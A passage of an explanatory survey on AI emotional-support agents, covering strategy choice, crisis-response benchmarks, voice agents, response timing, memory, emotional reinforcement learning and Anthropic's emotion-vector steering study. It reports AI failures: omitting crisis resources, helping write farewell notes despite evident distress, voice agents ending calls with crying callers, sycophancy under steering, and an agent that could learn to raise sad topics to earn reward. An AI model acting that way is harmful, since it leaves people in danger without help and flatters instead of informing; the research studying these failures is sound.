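Participants chatted with both versions about their own problems, in 100 conversations. They preferred the version that chose its strategies by 56 to 36, with the rest tied. They also found it better at exploring their situation, by 54 to 37, and at making suggestions, by 48 to 27, though Liu and colleagues report these two differences as significant only by a looser standard. It was also rated better at comforting, by 47 to 39, but that difference could be chance. Timing probably matters less for comforting, since kindness is less likely than advice to come at a bad moment.

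The experiment supports choosing each move to fit the conversation, but it doesn't show how many questions should come before the first suggestion. The model learned only what a trained supporter would probably do next and had no information about whether the supporter's choices helped.

Larger models often give advice immediately. The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found reaches advice within a single reply, whereas an ESConv conversation averages about 30 messages. A Reddit post may get no second turn, so there was some reason for the models in that study to give advice right away. There is less reason in a conversation, where an agent that immediately suggests writing to the brother may be suggesting something the user has already tried ten times.

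### PEER's reasoning steps

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, complain that even strong models often fall back on generic empathy and premature advice, though they don't measure how often. Their remedy is to make the model reason about the conversation in three steps before it replies:

1. It analyses the history to identify the person's problem and the current stage of support. For the message about the father, it might note that the person has raised a death, self-blame and a silent brother, and that nobody has explored any of them yet.
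2. It infers the person's emotional state from the text and, if there is one, a picture of the face. Here that might be strongly negative, with sadness and guilt.
3. It selects a support strategy, such as a question, and then writes the reply to match.

To get training data, the researchers had GPT-4o draft reasoning and replies for existing support conversations. Twenty annotators marked individual steps as right or wrong and compared the drafted replies with the originals. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on the results, then used reinforcement learning with a second model as the judge. The judge gave half a point for each correct step, half a point if the reply was at least as good as a reference, and one point if the output included every part. A complete output with sound reasoning but a poor reply could therefore still earn 2.5 out of 3 points.

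Wang and colleagues also reduced the reward for repetition. They divided it by a factor that grows with the reply's similarity to the earlier conversation (s₁) and to the model's other attempts at the same turn (s₂):

adjusted reward = reward / ((1 + τs₁)(1 + τs₂))

τ is close to 0 for very short replies, so that "hello" is not penalized, and close to 1 for long ones. If τ is 1 and both similarities are 0.5, a reward of 3 shrinks to 3 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 1.33.

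The table shows how each stage of training changed the results. In the first three columns, a language model played the person seeking support. A conversation succeeded if the person's mood score rose above 100 and failed if it fell below 10. The diversity scores come from a separate test with model judges.

| Version | Final mood | Success | Failure | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5 | 41.5% | 16.5% | 77.4 |
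| Original model, told to follow the steps | 68.4 | 28.5% | 19.0% | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the annotated conversations | 26.0 | 4.5% | 47.5% | 62.6 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 73.5 | 42.5% | 13.5% | 67.9 |
| With the repetition penalty added (full PEER) | 85.1 | 43.5% | 4.5% | 78.5 |

Giving this model the steps only as instructions did not help it, although the same instructions improved the mood scores of three weaker models. Training it to imitate the annotated conversations made it much worse. Reinforcement learning reversed the decline, and most of the gain over the original model came with the repetition penalty. Full PEER mainly prevented bad conversations, since the success rate barely changed.

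In these figures, diversity fell during fine-tuning and partly recovered with reinforcement learning, although Wang and colleagues blame reinforcement learning for repetitive replies. PEER also scored lower on safety than the original model (91.6 versus 98.8).

Strategy choices are also hard to supervise. In a test, the judge caught only 43 percent of the choices that annotators had marked as wrong, and GPT-4o caught 11 percent. A model can therefore often get credit for a poor choice.

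Wang and colleagues' example of PEER shows how hard it is to judge when to move from sympathy to advice. A person says they feel lost in a new world, miss simpler times and wish they could adapt. The supporter has offered sympathy twice but has not asked what changed. PEER's reasoning is that it is time to move towards action, and its reply proposes talking about a routine. The reply is far shorter and more natural than the original model's, but a question would have been better than advice because nobody has identified the problem yet.

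### Replies that reveal what the user needs

When an agent can't tell what kind of help someone wants, it can choose a reply that will help it find out. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called UKA that calculates which reply to choose for this purpose. UKA keeps several written guesses about the user's need, such as "wants to talk about the guilt" and "wants help reaching the brother".

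After each message from the user, the model estimates how likely a person with each need would have been to write it. The score ℓ for a need is the average log-probability of the message's words, or pieces of words. UKA turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If the first guess scores −2 and the second −3, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent.

UKA then drafts several replies and predicts how a person with each need would answer them. "I'm so sorry about your dad" would get a thank-you in either case, so it reveals little. "What's been hardest since March?" might get an answer about the flight from one person and about the brother from the other. To measure this, UKA represents each predicted answer as a vector eᵢ, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and compares it with the average vector μ. With M guesses, the score for a reply is:

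S = 1 − (1/M) Σ cos(eᵢ, μ)

The score is 0 if two predicted answers point in the same direction and about 0.29 if they are at right angles.

During training, UKA favours revealing replies that its stored notes on emotional support don't yet cover, and it adds what it learns to the notes. In use, it favours replies that the notes support and gives extra weight to revealing ones. Xu and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated users, UKA beat the methods they compared it with on three benchmarks.

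A tentative suggestion can reveal what someone wants, as a question can. But the score doesn't measure how hard it is for the person to answer. Someone who has just written "Anyway" may least want to answer the question that would reveal the most.

### When recognition doesn't lead to action

In a crisis, the usual order may be wrong. If the writer then said they couldn't see the point of living, the agent should ask about immediate danger and offer a way to reach human help, without waiting to finish exploring the grief.

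In the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The study behind the article was probably done at the company Scale AI, where Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm for *DistressBench*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

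Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. There were 299 conversations with one user message, and nearly all the rest had three. Each conversation came with a list of criteria for a good final reply. A language model drafted the criteria, and the clinicians reworded 88.5 percent of them, added others and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. A model's score is the share of the total weight that it earns. In a simplified example, acknowledging the person's pain has a weight of 12 and giving the American crisis line's number has a weight of 18. A reply that does only the first scores 12/30, or 40 percent.

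Three language models judged each criterion by majority vote, and they agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another. The best model scored 88.4 percent and the median model 71.4 percent. Replies that the clinicians had edited or written scored 98.7 percent, but the clinicians could see the criteria.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best score by any model |
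|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 scored conversations, but in 35.3 percent of these they missed at least one criterion for directing the person to help. The rate ranged from 15.9 percent for the strongest model to 69.6 percent for the weakest.

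Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the responses that missed a criterion and found that 94.5 percent still included some route to human help, and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, the model had mentioned a route earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one that counted. The usual failure was therefore incomplete or overly general guidance, which is less alarming than the headline in TIME but could still matter a great deal to someone in danger.

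The models could usually tell which reply met a criterion. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them their own failed reply beside a clinician's, first without mentioning the criterion and then with it. In cases that made up 85 percent of the lost scoring weight, the model did not judge the clinician's reply better at first, but identified it as the one that met the criterion once the criterion was mentioned. When the missing item was a crisis resource, the models defended leaving it out in 39 percent of their explanations. They may sometimes have been right, because giving a phone number to someone who wants to talk can feel dismissive. The study doesn't establish whether the models or the clinicians had better judgment.

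The scoring also favours long replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models. A person in crisis may not read such a long reply. The model fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length, although that adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes some space.

Other tests had similar results. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a model that nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged people to reach out to someone, but named a specific resource in only 41 percent of its replies and tended to close off the conversation. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the startup Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide risk. GeekWire reports that leading models in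 Mpathic's tests often recognised distress but fell short of what clinicians would consider adequate.

Models recognise distress less reliably when the user asks for help with a task. Axios' *Study* (2026) covers more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

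## Carrying emotion through voice, timing and memory

On a phone call, the person whose father died might say "Anyway" briskly, which probably means they want to change the subject. If they say it after four seconds of silence, in a voice about to break, they probably don't, although the transcript would be the same.

### What a transcript leaves out

*Prosody* is variation in pitch, loudness, timbre, speed and pauses, according to *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test of empathy in models that process speech. It can change what a sentence means. For example, "I'm fine" can express reassurance, irritation, resignation, sarcasm or distress (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, 2026).

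People also use sound to manage whose turn it is. Short listening sounds such as "mm-hm", known as *backchannels*, show attention without taking over the conversation. Listeners predict when a speaker will finish and plan their reply in advance, as *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) notes. A text agent needs none of this because it receives each message complete.

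Many voice agents are pipelines of three programs. The first transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and the third reads the reply aloud. Most of the emotional information in the voice is lost at the first step. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reports that the transcription program Whisper left out every added hesitation and repetition in 150 test calls. It also dropped 35 of 36 second voices, such as someone coaching the caller. The program that reads the reply aloud therefore has no information about how the user sounded.

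A designer can have the transcriber add labels such as "crying", but in Mangla's test, labels for emotions and sounds improved the pipeline's decisions only slightly. Alternatively, a single model can take in and produce speech directly, so that the user's tone can affect both the words and the sound of the reply, though it may not do so in practice.

### Detecting a feeling and acting on it

*EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 speech models on 1,137 short, neutrally worded scripts. Speech software read each script in different styles, such as sobbing, whispering or laughing. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the voice and what it implied, then replied to the speaker. Most could reply aloud, and the rest replied only in text. The table shows three of the models. Its tone scores come from a smaller sample of replies that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and three human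 evaluators rated.

| Model | Identifying vocal cues | Reasoning from words and voice | Fitting tone, rated by Gemini (1–5) | Fitting tone, rated by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 66% | 68% | 3.34 | 2.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 61% | 58% | 3.27 | 3.73 |
| Step-Audio | 41% | 46% | 3.35 | 4.15 |

GPT-4o-Audio was the best of the three at identifying how someone sounded, but people liked its tone least. They found its voice formal and the others softer and warmer. The Gemini ratings did not reflect this difference, which is a reason to distrust speech benchmarks that rely only on model judges.

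These models are now old, but newer ones have a related problem. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two Qwen3.5 systems. In one scenario, the agent was an emergency dispatcher calling back someone whose call had dropped. The caller cried while insisting that everything was fine. Each system ended the call in all five of its runs, as it did when the caller sounded calm. In another scenario, the systems approved a bank transfer for a customer who sounded frightened in 19 of 20 runs.

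Three of the four systems could reliably identify the crying or fear when the researchers asked about it directly. The researchers then told the systems to attend to the caller's tone and not to act on the words alone if the caller sounded distressed. This made them more cautious about the bank transfer, but the dispatcher still ended the call in 19 of 20 runs. The systems mentioned the caller's distress more often, so the instruction increased expressed empathy with almost no effect on what the agent did for the caller.

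The voices were synthetic and there were only five runs per condition, but Mangla found a similar pattern in a much larger test of 28 systems in September 2026. Mangla wrote 183 scenarios in which the right action depended on how the caller sounded or on background noise. The median system scored no better than a pipeline that used only the transcript.

When the four leading systems recognised a state such as panic, gasping or grief, they usually responded to it, going ahead with the routine action only 6 percent of the time. For quieter states, such as confusion, resignation or tears over a debt, they went ahead 52 percent of the time. In one call, an elderly person with slurred speech said, "I'm alright, dear." All four systems identified the slurring but logged a routine check-in instead of requesting a welfare check.

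About 20 volunteers played some of the same calls as a game. They chose the routine action in 26 percent of their answers about quiet states, compared with 57 percent for the leading systems on the same calls. The volunteers had learned from the game that the voice mattered, which probably helped them, but they hadn't seen the written rules that the systems received for many of the calls.

Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the leading systems' scores by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions would raise them by 0.28. One of the four systems, Gemini 3.7 Flash, acted correctly on 40 percent of emotional calls when the instructions didn't say what to do about the feeling. It reached 83 percent when given a description of the voice and an explicit rule. When it described callers itself, it often understated the emotion it had detected, for example by calling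 a sobbing person "stressed and weary".

Choosing an action on a business call is different from comforting someone. But when Ayllon and colleagues at the voice company Hume AI had people rate spoken replies, they also found that some agents responded mainly to the transcript. Compared with a human partner, then, current voice agents mostly do not act on the quiet feelings they detect. Someone who says "Anyway" in a flat voice is likely to be in one of the emotional states that these systems override.

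### Listening and speaking at once

Many voice agents wait for the user to finish before they reply. A *full-duplex* agent listens while it speaks, so the user can interrupt it and it can make listening sounds while the user talks. OpenAI brought full-duplex conversation to ChatGPT in July 2026 with GPT-Live, as Sweezy (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* that the new mode acknowledges people as they speak and slows down on request.

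*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes Full-Duplex-Bench, a common test of whether an agent replies when the user finishes, responds to an interruption, and stays quiet when the user only pauses. A later version includes sounds the user makes to show they are listening. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) explains that the agent should stop if the user says "wait, no" but carry on if the user says "mm-hm".

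Pauses are the hardest part to handle. *D2* (2026) presents a full-duplex version of the speech model Qwen3-Omni, which processes sound in short chunks. Longer chunks make it slower to respond but more likely to wait through a speaker's pauses.

| Chunk length | Average delay before replying | Replies when the user finishes | Waits through the user's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 s | 0.52 s | 99.2% | 21.3% |
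| 0.32 s | 0.71 s | 100% | 25.5% |
| 0.64 s | 1.01 s | 99.2% | 55.1% |
| 1.04 s | 1.38 s | 100% | 61.6% |

At the fastest setting, the model started talking during almost four out of five pauses. This makes its near-perfect score for replying less impressive, since an agent that speaks at every pause will rarely miss its turn.

Many commercial systems use a simpler rule and treat a fixed length of silence as the end of the turn. For GPT Realtime the default is half a second, according to *People Making Conversation* (2026). If a caller says, "My brother hasn't answered me since," and pauses for two seconds before adding "Anyway," an agent with that default would already be talking about the brother. OpenAI also offers a setting that lets the agent wait longer.

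Pipelines can be quick too. *HiThink Turn* (2026) reports one that replies in 0.625 seconds on average and handles interruptions well. Speed therefore isn't the main thing agents lack in live conversation. A good listener can tell a pause for breath from one that invites an answer, and sometimes leaves a silence alone on purpose. Full-Duplex-Bench measures when an agent speaks, but not whether its "mm-hm" sounds sympathetic.

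### Delay as a design choice

Designers of text chatbots can choose how long the user waits for a reply. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) says that the companion chatbot Replika used a slight delay to seem more human, but that an artificial delay would be inappropriate in an emergency chatbot.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of response delay on 240 American adults who regularly used AI. Each participant did three writing tasks or three advice tasks with GPT-4o. The first word of every answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and the rest followed at a fixed speed. Participants then rated the answers from 1 to 7.

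The group with a 2-second delay rated thoughtfulness 5.76 on average, compared with 6.09 for the 9-second group and 6.11 for the 20-second group. The 9-second group rated usefulness higher than the 2-second group did (6.44 versus 6.19), but the 20-second group's rating was not significantly different from either. Delay had no significant effect on trust, clarity or how often people wrote to the model. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 14 percent suspected a technical problem.

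Each participant experienced only one speed and didn't choose it, so these results don't show that people prefer slow chatbots. The differences were about a third of a point or less, and the tasks had no real consequences. One advice task involved a friend's career change, but no participant sought comfort for a problem of their own.

Evidence from real use also points against simply adding a wait. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of a new one that appeared gradually. The same stored texts won 57 percent of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared at once. But among gradual answers, slower ones had no detectable advantage. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange also reduced the chance of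 a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. Visitors seem to have valued watching an answer appear, but extra waiting mostly discouraged them.

A delay can also mislead users in emotional conversations. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports that users of a supportive chatbot with a visible "thinking" display felt that it was pausing to understand their emotional needs. If a designer held back a finished reply about the father's death for nine seconds, the user might get the same impression even though the delay hadn't changed the reply. Tan and colleagues discuss this risk of deception and recommend telling users when a delay is deliberate.

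A person may be slow to answer "Dad died in March" but quick to answer a question about train times. The delays in Tan and colleagues' experiment were the same for every message, so the experiment didn't test whether varying them in this way would help.

### Remembering across sessions

If the person comes back in June and writes, "He finally rang," the agent needs to know who "he" is and why it matters. To continue the conversation well, it has to remember several kinds of information:

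- events and dates, such as the death in March and the flight the person didn't take
- people and relationships, such as the brother and his silence
- how the person likes to be supported, for example with questions before advice
- what has changed since, and what the agent itself said

A language model has no mood that lasts from one session to the next, so this continuity has to come from stored text. The simplest method is to give the model the whole history each time. Another is *retrieval*, in which a program turns each past session and the new message into vectors that represent their meaning, then finds the sessions closest to the message. The model then reads those sessions along with the new message.

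*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in emotional support. Its 18 fictional users have an average of 22 sessions each, spread over about 15 months. Some sessions came from ESConv, and GPT-4o wrote the rest, which people then checked. The benchmark has 1,209 questions about these histories, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 2. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o's own answers, with invented questions from the running example.

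| Ability | Example question | History only | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | When did the father die? | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Reasoning about time | Did the brother go silent before or after the death? | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Resolving conflicts | Is the brother still silent, now that he has rung? | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Understanding the user | Does this person welcome advice? | 1.13 | 1.19 |
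| Admitting ignorance | What illness did the father have? | 1.67 | 1.30 |

Retrieval helped most with facts and contradictions. It did little for understanding the person, and it made GPT-4o more likely to answer questions that couldn't be answered from the history. That could hurt here, since an agent that invented the father's illness might also tell the user whether an earlier flight would have saved him.

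For Mistral-24B, a smaller model, retrieving whole sessions worked better than retrieving single messages, probably because people reveal what matters to them in pieces. Retrieving eight sessions instead of four raised the share of the relevant material found from 65 to 82 percent but did not improve the answers.

In another test, models talked with simulated users. Without any history, GPT-3.5 still scored 2.95 out of 5 for long-term memory, largely because it made up plausible experiences and the judge gave it credit for them. With the history, GPT-4o scored a perfect 5 for memory, personalisation and emotional support. But GPT-4o was also the judge and the simulated user, and a separate measure found that its replies reflected only 35 percent of the recorded observations about the user. The perfect scores are therefore not strong evidence, although a good reply needn't mention every observation.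 The models in the study are also several generations old.

### Forgetting, unwelcome recall and frozen moods

Forgetting is the most obvious failure. If an agent forgets what a user said about their father and later asks how he is doing, it has probably lost the user's trust, however kind its next message is.

An agent can also hurt someone by bringing up a memory at the wrong time, which a tactful friend would avoid. Suppose the person asks for help booking a flight to Spain. A program that searches by similarity may retrieve the conversation about the flight home, and the agent may mention the father to someone who was looking forward to a holiday. ES-MemEval's five abilities don't include deciding when to leave a memory unmentioned.

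An agent can also keep responding to a mood that has passed. If it stored "grieving, blames themselves" in March, it may still write to them in a subdued tone in October, when they want to joke about their brother's cooking. The March session may match a new message about the brother better than the later session in which he rang, since similarity doesn't depend on recency. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that retrieval struggled with changes in a user's state. *A-MBER* (2026) adds that earlier memory benchmarks did not directly test whether a model can use the past to interpret how someone feels now.

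A friend updates their impression of someone at every meeting, often without trying, but an agent's notes stay the same until a program changes them. Dating each note and writing "felt guilty about the flight in March" instead of "feels guilty" would help. The agent should then treat the old feeling as a guess to check against the user's new message. It should also let the user see and delete what it has stored.

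## Whether the agent needs emotions of its own

A friend who hears about the father's death may feel sad for the rest of the day, and the sadness will affect what they say and whether they call again the next morning. An agent could reproduce some of these effects with stored notes and rules. But since the early 1970s, designers have also tried giving agents an internal state that works a little like an emotion. Recent language models have similar states, although nobody designed them.

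### Fear, anger and a store of sadness

PARRY, a 1971 program that imitated a paranoid patient, kept a simple model of its own mental state. Kenneth Colby and colleagues built it to study schizophrenia. As Patlan and colleagues describe it, when its anger value was high, the program chose from a set of hostile replies. If the other person mentioned the subject of its delusion, its fear value rose and it began a series of statements about the delusion. Its answer to the same question could therefore change depending on what had been said earlier.

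In 1972, psychologists could not tell transcripts of PARRY from those of real patients. Patlan and colleagues call this the first time a program passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. PARRY's role as a patient made this easier, because a judge could take an irrelevant or hostile answer as a symptom.

The Emotional Chatting Machine, which Hao Zhou, Minlie Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017, put an emotional state inside a neural network. The network received an emotion category for its reply, such as sadness, and wrote the reply one word at a time. An internal memory tracked how much of that emotion the network had yet to express. Each word could use some up, and training pushed the remaining amount towards zero by the end of the reply. An external memory let the network choose between ordinary and emotional words at each step.

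The machine's "sadness" lasted for a single reply, and the emotion category came from outside the system. It could express an emotion, but events in the conversation didn't cause that emotion. PARRY's variables were cruder, but they changed in response to what the other person said.

### Three places to put an emotion

Patlan and colleagues divide proposals for emotional reinforcement learning into three groups, by whether emotion changes the agent's reward, its state or the way it learns. Many of their examples come from robots and general learning agents, but they argue that the methods would also work for dialogue.

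The most common method adds a term to the reward. The agent has an internal *drive*, such as a need to express sadness, and earns extra reward when the drive falls:

total reward = r + w × (drive before − drive after)

Here r is the ordinary reward for a good reply, and w is the weight the designer gives to the agent's drive. Suppose the agent has just read the message about the father, and its drive to express sadness is 8. The table compares two replies using invented numbers.

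| Reply | Ordinary reward | Drive afterwards | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel so helpless." | 2 | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.0 | 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2 |
| "What was he like?" | 4 | 7 | 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 | 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 |

With the larger weight, the agent learns to talk about its own helplessness to someone whose father has died. "I feel so helpless" is one of Patlan and colleagues' own examples of a reply that would reduce the drive. The added term rewards the agent for relieving itself, which helps the user only if the designer has chosen the drive well. (Other designs compute the reward from the user's feelings instead.)

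The designer also has to penalize rises in the drive. If a sad topic raises the drive from 2 to 8, the agent should lose 3 points at a weight of 0.5, which cancels the 3 points it earns when the drive falls back to 2. An agent rewarded only for falls could learn to bring up sad topics so that it earns points when talking about them lowers the drive.

A designer can instead make the emotion part of the *state*, the information the agent uses to choose its next action. The robot Maggie took particular actions when its state was fear. Other researchers used a version of affect control theory in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over what kind of person it is, along with scores for valence, arousal and control. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It represents the model's emotional state as three numbers, for valence,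 arousal and dominance, and uses them to alter the model's internal activity. The paper studies how this state affects task performance and doesn't test how well the model comforts people.

In the last group of proposals, the emotion is a setting of the learning process. One such setting is the *discount factor*, γ, which determines how much a future reward counts now. Suppose a question about the father would earn a reward of 10 after five turns, while a stock condolence would earn 2 immediately. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, so the agent asks the question. If γ is 0.5, the later reward is worth about 0.3, so the agent offers the condolence.

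Patlan and colleagues report that researchers have linked fear to a low γ, and that low levels of the brain chemical serotonin are associated with impulsive behaviour in people. They also report that dopamine neurons in trained monkeys responded to a light that predicted a reward instead of to the reward itself, much as a learning program's error signal does. These parallels may be useful to a designer, but a program that prefers quick rewards doesn't necessarily feel fear.

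### A body that can be harmed

PARRY's designers could set its fear to any number without consequences for PARRY. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues think this lack of stakes is the main problem. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Damasio, argued in *Science Robotics* that work on artificial empathy had focused on understanding and performing empathy and had overlooked affect. They believe AI must be vulnerable and fully empathic to avoid behaving like a sociopath.

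USC Dornsife, the college where Damasio works, explains the comparison. Human sociopaths feel little or no concern for other people's pain, but they do fear consequences for themselves. An AI system feels nothing, so neither sympathy nor fear can hold it back.

Damasio and Kingson Man had already proposed a way to build a vulnerable machine. A living body has to keep its temperature, energy and other conditions within narrow limits, and Damasio holds that feelings register how well it is doing this. A robot made of soft, easily damaged material, with sensors throughout its body, could regulate itself to stay intact. It would have a drive like the one in the reward formula, except that the value would depend on the robot's actual condition. In principle, it could also learn to treat signs of damage in others as it treats damage to itself.

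The comparison with sociopaths also reveals a weakness in the proposal. Sociopaths have vulnerable bodies and regulate them well, so vulnerability can't be enough to produce concern for others. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that vulnerability is necessary, but a designer would still need to supply the concern. Without it, a machine that fears damage might protect itself at other people's expense.

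The proposal is also mainly about preventing harmful decisions. Language models without bodies already write replies that people rate as more empathic than those of health professionals, so an agent doesn't need a body to express empathy.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Language models may have emotion-like states for a different reason: they learn from human writing. Predicting what an angry customer will write next is easier with some representation of anger. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the most detailed study of such representations so far, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. It examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer Claude models have since replaced.

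They began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". They extracted a pattern of internal activity for each word, which they call an *emotion vector*, as follows:

1. Claude wrote 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The instructions told it to convey the emotion through actions, thoughts and circumstances, without using the word or a direct synonym.
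2. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers. They averaged the activity over each story from the 50th token (a word or piece of a word), by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged these results across all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. If the average for "guilty" were (5, 3) and the overall average (4, 1), the guilty vector would be (1, 2). The real vectors are far longer.
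4. They recorded activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed its main patterns from every vector, so that the vectors would reflect emotion more than ordinary features of text.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great because a painkiller had taken away all their pain, and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the user mentioned a dose of 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when they mentioned 1,000. The user was cheerful in both versions, so the vector reflected the danger and not the user's mood.

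A vector that becomes active at the right moments may still have no effect on what the model does. The Llama experiment in which a classifier identified emotions from the model's internal activity did not settle whether there is an effect. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for one by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activity while it runs and observing what changes.

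Their first steering experiment concerned preferences. They wrote 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between two at a time, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They then calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

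The researchers then steered the model only while it read one half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, those with stronger correlations in the first part of the experiment tended to have larger effects (r = 0.85).

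So the vectors influence the model's choices, but it is less clear that they put the model in a good or bad mood. The steering acted on the words describing an activity, and may instead have made the activity seem better or worse.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term *functional emotions* to mean that the model behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would, because of its internal representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that the model feels anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to the use of "memory" for computers. A laptop has memory in the sense that it stores and retrieves information, but nobody supposes that it experiences remembering. Rust thinks another word would probably have caused less confusion, but admits that good alternatives are hard to find.

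### A representation for the moment

Claude's emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage and to what the model is about to write. A person's emotions last longer. Someone who gets terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence a minute later.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared activity at the end of a user's message with activity just before Claude's reply, in cases where the user's feelings called for a different emotion in response. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The "loving" vector rose before the reply whatever the user had expressed.

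The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user, Claude and characters in a story, so they aren't specific to Claude. The researchers found one set of representations for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's, and both worked the same way when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the assistant. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's emotions affect the performance.

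For the message about the father, the "guilty" vector would probably be active at the sentence about flying home, and the "loving" vector just before the reply. If the user then asked for a story about a furious pirate, the vectors would represent the pirate's anger. The model could return to a gentle tone afterwards, because it can use the earlier messages to determine the right tone again.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a more lasting state. They trained a classifier to identify what a character felt even when the character hid it or talked about something else. Its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 percent, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training examples. A lasting state may still exist in a form the method can't detect. If there isn't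 one, an agent that seems sad for a whole conversation is producing that sadness anew with each word.

### Kindness, agreement and harshness

The most important finding for emotional support is that steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic. Steering it away from these emotions made it less sycophantic but harsher. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in conversations where users held unlikely beliefs or pressed Claude to give up a correct position.

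In one conversation, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters and was now scared to paint. Without steering, Claude politely explained why coincidences can look like predictions, suggested a test, and said the fear was worth addressing. With "loving" added, it told the user not to fear their gift and to paint "the sunrise after storms". With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it had without steering. With "calm" subtracted, it swore, told the user they were having a breakdown, and ordered them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

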